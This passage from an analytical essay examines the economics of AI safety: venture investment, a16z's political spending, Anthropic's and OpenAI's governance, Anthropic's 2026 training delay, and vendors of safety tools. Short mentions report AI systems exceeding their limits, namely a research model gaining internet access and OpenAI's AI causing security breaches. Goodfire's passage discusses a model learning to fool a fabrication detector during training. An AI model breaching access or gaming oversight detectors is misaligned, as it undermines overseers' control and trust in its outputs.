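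### Whether owning the shares changed a16z's conduct

a16z's record gives little reason to hope that selling shares to an accelerationist will change the buyer's politics. In August 2025, eleven months after the SSI round and three months after the firm announced its investment in LMArena, Fortune (2025) reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, the $100 million super PAC network. The network would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

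NOTUS reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network's main committee $12.5 million in 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the committee raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from a16z and its two founders. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributed to the two men $50 million of the $75.5 million the committee had raised from its launch to the end of March. The $50 million is about four times SafeWorld's entire round, in which a16z was one investor among many. Latin Times, citing a New York Times count, put all disclosed federal donations by the firm and its founders at more than $115 million, which was more than George Soros or Elon Musk had given but included money intended to influence cryptocurrency policy.

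The Leading the Future network spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who was running for Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind Public First. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not use its money on elections.

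Bores lost in June, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the November general election, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

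Election results may understate what the money achieved. Sledge traces the method to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, and may decide to work on something else, a decision that would not appear in a count of wins and losses. Leading the Future also finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

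For a16z, owning a testing company and opposing a testing law may not be contradictory, because a firm that trusts markets can treat a private seal of approval as a substitute for a government test. The firm also has a financial reason to oppose such a law. Mandatory independent testing might bring LMArena or SafeWorld more customers, but many of a16z's other AI companies could have to pay for the tests. The safety holdings would have to be very large for their gains to outweigh those costs.

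The purchases may have moderated a16z in ways that left no public trace. Its political spending grew along with the fight over state AI laws, but the firm might have spent even more without a stake in SSI. The terms of its investments would be better evidence of a change. Adekoya suggests that investors release further funding only after a company meets safety milestones. SSI's backers have announced no such condition, and the only investor pressure in the press reports is for a product.

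### Funds that exist to invest in safety

Specialist safety funds have a different motive, though much of what they buy would also appeal to an ordinary investor. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston describes his Safe AI Fund as small, without giving a figure, and promises founders weekly meetings and help finding customers. He treats acceleration as settled and asks only whether it can happen safely. Of the six kinds of company he would like to back, one would make tools for aligning or understanding advanced models. The others would improve information security, help people recognise disinformation, warn of new pathogens, produce superhuman forecasts, or help negotiate treaties and trade.

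Several of these would make society harder to harm, which is a good use of money, but they wouldn't make any AI model safer. Superhuman forecasting is harder to classify. It could warn governments of a crisis, but it is also an advanced capability that hedge funds would pay for.

Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, made a more technical investment in November 2026, when it co-led a $2.2 million round in Sequent with Frachtis. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) explains the product. An engineer writes a rule in ordinary language, for example that no user may withdraw more than their balance. An AI system searches for a mathematical proof that the software obeys the rule in every case. A separate program that uses no AI checks each step, so a wrong proof fails even if it looks convincing.

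Sequent grew out of a mistake by its chief executive, Charles Cooper, who had introduced a flaw into a tool for writing financial software. In July 2023 attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects. Curve is now Sequent's first paying customer. The technique might one day help to check code written by advanced AI systems, and Sequent's other founder, Ramana Kumar, used to work on safety at Google DeepMind. Tallinn may have looked at the company because he is concerned about catastrophe, but for now Curve, like SafeWorld's customers, wants protection against its own losses rather than against catastrophe.

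Other specialists work even earlier in a company's life. Seldon runs an accelerator, a short programme of money and advice for new founders, and Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme (for "defensive acceleration") helps people start companies that build protective technology. Halcyon makes grants as well as investments. All of them depend on larger investors to take over later, because a growing company soon needs more money than a small fund can provide.

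General investors followed Tallinn into Anthropic, whose $65 billion round in 2026 was more than 500 times the size of the first round he led. But Anthropic is a frontier developer, and they could see how it might make enormous profits. It is too early to tell whether they will also follow him into Sequent, a safety vendor. General venture firms led SafeWorld's first round, so it did not need a specialist to invest first. A specialist fund probably makes the most difference to a company that ordinary investors find too strange at first but attractive a few years later. If they never invest, the company will need money from a donor or a government.

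### The sums in proportion

Adekoya roughly estimates that American AI startups raised about $100 billion in 2024. Based on PitchBook's numbers, they raised about $355 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. SSI raised $8 billion over two years, which equals a little over 2% of that half-year total. The SafeWorld and Sequent rounds together come to $14.4 million, which American AI companies raised every eleven minutes on average during that half-year. Even a hundred rounds of the same average size would equal only about 0.2% of the half-year total, so the case for investing in small safety vendors has to rest on what they build.

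Nobody outside a16z knows what the firm would have bought instead, because venture firms rarely mention the companies they passed over. The funding rounds give some evidence of whether a16z's money was replaceable. SafeWorld described its round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than the company accepted, so another investor could almost certainly have taken a16z's place. SSI's case in 2024 is less clear, because Business Day found that investors were losing interest in companies of that kind. Yet within a year Greenoaks, Alphabet and Nvidia had invested and Meta had tried to buy the company, so it is hard to believe that Sutskever would have gone without funding for long.

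## Safety-branded frontier developers and the ownership rules meant to bind them

Safe Superintelligence has had no customers so far. Anthropic also presents safety as its purpose, but it sells its models and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, justified building a technology they feared by arguing that research on dangerous AI needs advanced models, which take a great deal of capital to train. They reasoned that investors will supply that much only to a company with revenue, and that revenue depends on releasing models as good as those of competitors. A company that accepts this argument ends up competing to build the technology it was founded to make safe.

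### How a safety company comes to build frontier models

The claim that safety research needs frontier models has some merit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

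Needing access to the models does not mean that researchers must work for a company that builds them. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Later that autumn METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on Anthropic's pace of development after the company had invited it to review internal data and interview staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The founders could reply that such access depends on a developer's goodwill, and that developers offered little access in 2021. Still, the argument is partly circular, because the danger comes from the same models that researchers need in order to study it.

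Nobody disputes the need for capital, and the sums Anthropic raised grew quickly after the first round, which Jaan Tallinn led.

| Date | Sum raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | about $1 billion |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
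| November 2026 (listing) | $79 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The early investors did not insist on revenue, and Anthropic had no public product for its first two years. But sympathetic individuals can't provide $30 billion, and the investors who can want to see sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. It reached roughly $81 billion by 31 October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

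Anthropic has also committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to Dina, which is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. The payments are presumably spread over many years, but Anthropic can make them only if it keeps growing. Google, Nvidia and AMD, which are among its suppliers, led a separate $26 billion share purchase alongside the listing.

How much commercial pressure Anthropic is under today depends on how one reads its accounts. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and took it as a sign of the scale of spending. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), attributes the loss to an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record them as a larger debt as the shares rose in value. On his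 reading, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. If so, Anthropic could have afforded to hold back a model for months. The pressure comes from its purchase commitments and its shareholders' expectations.

Customers seem to notice quickly when a model falls behind. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz considers that poor by the company's standards and attributes much of it to quality, since users disliked several of its models while a new one from OpenAI impressed them. A customer comparing products can't easily tell a company that has held back its best model for safety from one whose best model is mediocre. The founders' argument is hardest to defend here, because each release that sustains revenue also gives competitors a reason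 to hurry.

### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the company's governance as "novel" and consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Mowshowitz found, however, that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The company would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

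Lawyers write a prospectus to protect the company from shareholders who might later sue, so they have reason to promise as little as possible about safety. This makes the prospectus informative about what the company is prepared to be held to. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote very little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Securities law requires a company to warn people buying its shares, but it doesn't cover people who own no shares and are harmed by its models, and the price doesn't account for that harm either.

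Anthropic has published very little about what safety costs it. Amodei wrote in September that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no number. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company was spending almost all its revenue on research and development and expected the share to fall to 65%. Those figures cover both capabilities and safety research, so they do not give the safety share required for the displacement model.

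A published number would not settle the matter either, because outsiders would also need somebody independent to check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that computing power.

There is better evidence that Anthropic has sometimes accepted a commercial loss. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute put government business at risk, but it concerned how a customer would use the models. A company can be strict about how its models are used while building more powerful models as fast as it can.

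### What the ownership rules compel

Anthropic's founders expected commercial pressure and set up three defences against it: benefit-corporation status, a trust that chooses directors, and founder control of the shareholder vote. Most of these rules protect managers who choose to act safely but do not force them to.

Because Anthropic is a benefit corporation, its directors must also balance the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Delaware law requires the directors to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have served the company's stated purpose. Courts will accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably strike. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors are therefore well protected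 if they give up profit for safety, but they also have little to fear from the people they endanger if they do the opposite. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this status. If any did, other investors made up for it, as the final price of $83 was above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

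Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks stronger. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and through a special class of shares they elect and can remove a majority of the board. They can't order the company to delay a model, but they can replace directors who refuse to delay it. This works only if the trustees are willing to use that power and enough of the directors are their appointees to win a vote.

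In October 2026, directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not hold a majority on the company's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) works out from the certificate of incorporation that the board had seven seats. The Trust was entitled to fill four, but one was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, one of the shareholders' directors, could break a tie. While the trustees left their fourth seat empty, their directors could not outvote him without support from another shareholder-chosen director.

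The Trust can also be overruled. Its governing agreement is secret, but loops presumed that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the trustees to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left, and he thinks they are better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The appointments give that last view some support. The Trust's directors include a co-founder of Netflix and the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. These people know how to supervise a large institution, but they may not be able to tell whether an unreleased model is dangerous, and they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own staff.

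For now the founders hold most of the power, because the listing gave a company they control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Euronews' *Five things you need to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) describes this as leaving shareholders with little say. The angry investors SAN imagines on quarterly calls after a competitor releases a stronger chatbot therefore couldn't vote Amodei out. They could still sell their shares, and a falling price would matter to employees paid in shares and make new computers more expensive to finance.

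The founders do not have to use this freedom for safety. Each of the seven was due to sell about $250 million in shares in the listing and keep a stake worth more than $17 billion, according to figures in ABC News. The structure relies on them caring more about the mission than about another billion dollars, and they may well do so.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried a different rule, a cap on investors' returns. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019, needing money for computers, it created a subsidiary that could take investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit.

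OpenAI's cap on investor returns was a real obligation, but it governed who would get the money if the company became extremely profitable, so it addressed concerns about inequality better than concerns about accidents. Until an investment had returned 100 times its cost, another dollar of profit was worth as much to the investor as in any other company. Very few venture investments return that much, so the cap did almost nothing to weaken the incentive to release products quickly.

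OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to keep the company's work safe by controlling it. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within a week. The directors had the legal right to remove him but couldn't make the employees stay, and without them the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

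OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control in 2024, but compromised in October 2025 after opposition. The operating company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The nonprofit therefore exchanged its claim on all profits above the cap for ordinary shares, which gain value whenever the company does.

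OpenAI's new rules are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that its directors consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, whereas Anthropic's directors may weigh profit. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can also stop a release. But when the restructuring took effect, the boards of the Foundation and the company had nearly the same members, and a director who wants to release a model can usually justify it by the mission.

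### Promises a company can rewrite

Ownership rules are hard to change, so companies put their detailed safety promises elsewhere. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of danger and the protections each required, and the company committed to stop training more powerful models if it could not put those protections in place in time. This commitment came closer to compelling a pause than anything in Anthropic's corporate charter, but the board could amend the policy.

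Anthropic loosened the policy when it began to constrain the company. In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model that might have needed the next level of security, Anthropic narrowed that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model. It then applied the stronger protections, which were stricter than any it had used before. The larger change came in February 2026, when *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its central promise to stop. Under the new version, it would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers.

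The same revision tightened other rules, requiring Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. In September 2026 it added the embedded evaluators. Anthropic has generally moved from promising to stop towards promising to let outsiders inspect its work, which is useful if someone can act on what they find. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter by the political communication scholar David Karpf, points out that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can't impose any.

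### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay gave outsiders a chance to see how these arrangements work under pressure. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to allow time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

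He announced other restraints at the same time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had paused model launches, which costs it sales more directly than a delay in training. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This restriction is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the speedup.

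Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day at $106.45, adding about $260 billion to the company's value. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that they had fallen below the $83 issue price in the previous week. One day's movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence, and the rise may have had other causes, but it does count against the fear that investors would not tolerate any delay. They may have reckoned that a six-week delay would cost little, or that the laws Amodei proposed in the same essay would hold back Anthropic's competitors too.

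The delay probably bought very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland adds that the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments in the meantime. A model that starts training in January will benefit from work that one started in November would have missed.

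The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would carry on with a slightly older model. In September, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the slowdown to a car in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing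 from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who would prefer a full pause. They also cover only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than a delay of two or three days.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter asked whether it was safetywashing, meaning presenting ordinary business as progress on safety, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be moving to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be hard to explain as part of a normal training cycle. Embedded evaluators could settle the question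 if they were free to publish what they saw.

Amodei and his colleagues chose to delay training at Anthropic, though no ownership rule required them to. The founders' votes and the company's status as a public benefit corporation protected them in that choice, and would also have protected them if they had started training on time.

### A race to the top, or a faster race

Amodei defends the whole course with an argument he calls the race to the top. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits who join because of it tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press, he says. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he thinks the influence on other companies outweighs the acceleration,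 and that Anthropic has shown its good faith by repeatedly giving up revenue or part of its lead.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced other developers. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with its call to slow down. Public agreement did not bind them to act, however, and Amodei was not the first to ask. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI development. They wrote that every company was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but it did so after a research model gained limited internet access. That incident seems at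 least as good an explanation for the pause as Anthropic's example.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic competes on both safety practices and speed, and draws other companies into doing the same. He argues that if its safety practices are still far short of what superintelligence requires, the benefit of competitors copying them doesn't make up for the harm of competitors speeding up. He likes the use of recruiting to spread safety practices, but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about them.

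Hypothetical odds help illustrate the disagreement. A commenter defending Anthropic supposed that things go well 80% of the time if it builds the most advanced AI and 60% of the time if a competitor does. If we further assume that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall odds of things going well are 67% with it in the race. If it leaves and competitors behave the same, the odds fall to 60%. But if competitors would hurry less without it, raising their odds to 70%, the world would be better off without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example also makes competitors safer while it stays, raising their odds from 60% to 65%, the total with Anthropic is 70% too, and the two effects cancel. Nobody has measured either effect, which is why informed people can disagree so completely about the company.

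Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that Amodei should decide how fast frontier AI develops. He agrees that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and notes that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. He adds in his newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Karpf's objection to leaving the decision to Amodei holds even if Amodei is sincere, because the next chief executive may not be.

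Amodei wants legislation, partly because the companies may not be able to slow down together without it. He wrote in September that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to restrict competition by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law normally protects customers from companies that agree to hold back a product, and it makes no obvious exception for a product that might be dangerous to everyone else. A company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November, but it then puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that keep going.

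Employees have more freedom than their employers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to resign. Amodei's account of recruiting gives some support to that advice, because if job candidates can change a company by explaining why they turned it down, experienced researchers who leave and say why should be able to change it too. The drawback is that somebody else will do their work. At Anthropic they would also give up a vote, because the listing created a class of shares that lets employees vote on certain limited matters. The employees who stay may one day help the founders overrule the Trust.

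## What buyers of AI safety products pay for

Anthropic can fund safety research with what it earns from its models. A safety vendor has no model to sell, so it needs other companies to pay for protection. Many do, even where no law requires it. If a bank's AI agent leaks customers' records, for example, the bank has to investigate, apologise and perhaps switch the agent off, and it loses some customers. It will then pay for a product that makes another leak less likely, as long as the product costs less than the loss the bank expects to avoid.

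### How much protection is worth to a buyer

A simple rule gives the most that a company should be willing to pay:

- Willingness to pay = reduction in probability × private loss

Private loss is the part of the harm that falls on the buyer. Suppose a failure would cost a firm $50 million, and a safety product lowers the yearly chance of it from 2% to 1%. The product is worth up to $500,000 a year to the firm. If the failure would do $10 billion of harm in total, the product is worth $100 million a year to society. A vendor that needs $2 million a year to supply it cannot sell it to this firm, although society would gain $98 million a year from the sale.

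A company's private loss can exceed the harm to everyone else. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, notes that Google lost more than $100 billion of market value in early 2023 after its Bard chatbot gave a wrong answer. The answer hurt hardly anyone, and investors were probably reacting to a sign that Google had fallen behind in AI. Companies therefore have plenty of reason to prevent public embarrassment, and much less to prevent a disaster that mostly harms strangers. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns, so its willingness to pay for prevention stops rising once a disaster would cost it everything.

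The rule gives a maximum price for one product. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modeled how much a firm should spend on computer security altogether. The firm's initial expected loss is the probability of a breach if it spends nothing more, multiplied by what the breach would cost. Spending more lowers that probability, and the firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. Because the most cost-effective measures come first, it reaches that point well before it has spent the whole initial expected loss. In the model, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of that loss.

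One of the two families of curves they studied shows where the figure comes from. In that family, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so S(z) = ve^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best budget is then z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL, which has a maximum of 1/e when x = e.

In the example above, the expected loss is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million a year, so the firm should spend at most about $368,000. If k has the value that justifies this maximum, spending that much would cut the risk from 2% to 0.74%. Someone bearing the full $10 billion loss would spend $2.3 million on the same protection and cut the risk to under 0.004%. The firm saves about $2 million by spending less, but that extra spending would have prevented about $73 million a year in expected harm to society.

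The 37% limit depends on Gordon and Loeb's assumptions that a firm cares only about average losses, makes a single decision, and faces a threat that doesn't adapt to its defences. Later critics constructed curves that meet the same basic conditions but justify spending half the expected loss or more. A safeguard that does nothing until it is nearly complete could also justify spending above the limit. For AI, the larger problem is that nobody knows v or the shape of the curve, so a security manager who applies the formula to AI agents is mostly guessing.

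### Why buyers struggle to judge quality

A company that wants protection also has to tell good products from bad ones. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars, in which a "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one. Suppose half the monitoring tools on sale would save a buyer $500,000 a year and the other half only $100,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $300,000 a year. If a good tool costs $350,000 a year to supply, its maker loses money on every sale and leaves the market, even though a price between $350,000 and $500,000 would have left both buyer and seller better off. Buyers then learn to expect poor tools and pay no more than $100,000 a year.

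Even an honest vendor has trouble proving its product's quality, because serious failures are rare and a good record therefore proves little. If a tool halves a 2% yearly risk, a hundred customers will on average suffer one failure in a year instead of two, and luck could easily produce either number with or without the tool. By contrast, a buyer can count a chatbot's factual errors in an afternoon. Vendors therefore have a reason to work on problems that customers can measure, even when other problems matter more.

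Some sellers have ways around the problem. A vendor with expert customers can cite them to less expert ones. Sequent's customers can rely on its machine-checked proofs without taking the company's word, but they still have to ask for a proof of the right rule. For example, a proof that no user can withdraw more than their balance does not show that the balance is correct.

### Products and customers

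The most established product is testing, often called red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. AI developers buy it, and so do companies about to launch a public chatbot. Runtime guardrails are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs after release and block whatever the customer's policy forbids. Truth Systems, for instance, turns the policies of law firms and other regulated businesses into such filters.

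Agent monitoring is newer, and corporate security departments are the main customers. WitnessAI controls what data agents can move. Keycard gives an agent permission for one task at a time instead of standing access to everything. Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, mostly suit organisations that train their own models. Formal verification, which Sequent does, appeals first to companies whose software holds money.

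*All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, by the market research seller New Market Pitch, describes 33 companies that raised money between January 2025 and March 2026. Four look for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Others prevent data leaks, detect deepfakes or produce the records that compliance staff need. None of the 33 descriptions mentions weapons or AI systems escaping human control. Some of the products may help with those dangers anyway, but customers buy them to avoid their own losses.

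### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, in June 2024. According to Contrary Research, Ho had argued six months earlier that startups working on short-term safety problems would "inadvertently position themselves to tackle long-term risks over time". McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team.

Goodfire's first product, Ember, used sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks that break a large model's internal activity into features people can name, such as "conciseness" or "the user is asking for code". A customer could search for a feature and turn it up or down. Early users included the Japanese retailer Rakuten and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Goodfire charged between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens (fragments of text) and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer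 that ran the most expensive model at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000. Unless some customers had larger private contracts, Ember could not have supported a company that investors valued at $200 million in April 2025.

Goodfire changed its pitch as it grew. When it raised $7 million in August 2024, it stressed how hard it was to safely deploy models that nobody understood. In early 2025 it said its mission was to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI". That April, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire promised to help businesses understand, guide and control their models, and named Anthropic among the investors.

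Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026. In its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company offered two services. One is "intentional design", which uses interpretability to control what a model learns in training. The other is extracting scientific knowledge from models that have found patterns people missed. Working with the company Prima Mente, Goodfire examined a model trained on chemical changes to DNA and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The announcement still called alignment "nonnegotiable", but Goodfire now states its goal as AI that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software", and it sells a platform called Silico. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises corrections about 90 times cheaper than having another language model judge the output, and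 about 30% more usable candidate materials from a model that designs them.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains intentional design with a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches it both the arithmetic and the slang. Goodfire breaks each training update into features, labels them, then keeps the ones for arithmetic and discards the ones for slang. Goodfire used a related method to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. A detector inside the model picks out likely fabrications, and training rewards the model for producing fewer.

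The model could learn to fool the detector instead of becoming more truthful. Goodfire therefore runs the detector on a frozen copy of the model, which training cannot change, and found that the detector still worked on the trained model afterwards. It also suggests keeping some interpretability tools out of training and using them only for testing. Otherwise, a customer who sees half as many errors could not easily tell whether the remaining ones had become harder to find.

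Goodfire has named many partners, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the nonprofit Arc Institute, but has not disclosed its revenue, so it is unclear how much these partners pay, if anything. The clearest sign of demand came from OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation to acquire it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Goodfire among four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards.

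OpenAI's interest fits the account of demand given above, since it sought protection after a costly failure. It also points to a risk for Goodfire, because the developers that most need interpretability can afford to do the work themselves. Contrary Research made this point in 2025, noting that Anthropic was investing heavily in its own research as well as in Goodfire.

### Alice

Alice has published something much closer to a sales figure. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) reports that the company began in 2018 as ActiveFence, and that its analysts tracked fraud rings and extremist networks for consumer platforms. The company kept their findings in a dataset called Rabbit Hole, which now supplies material for attacks on AI models.

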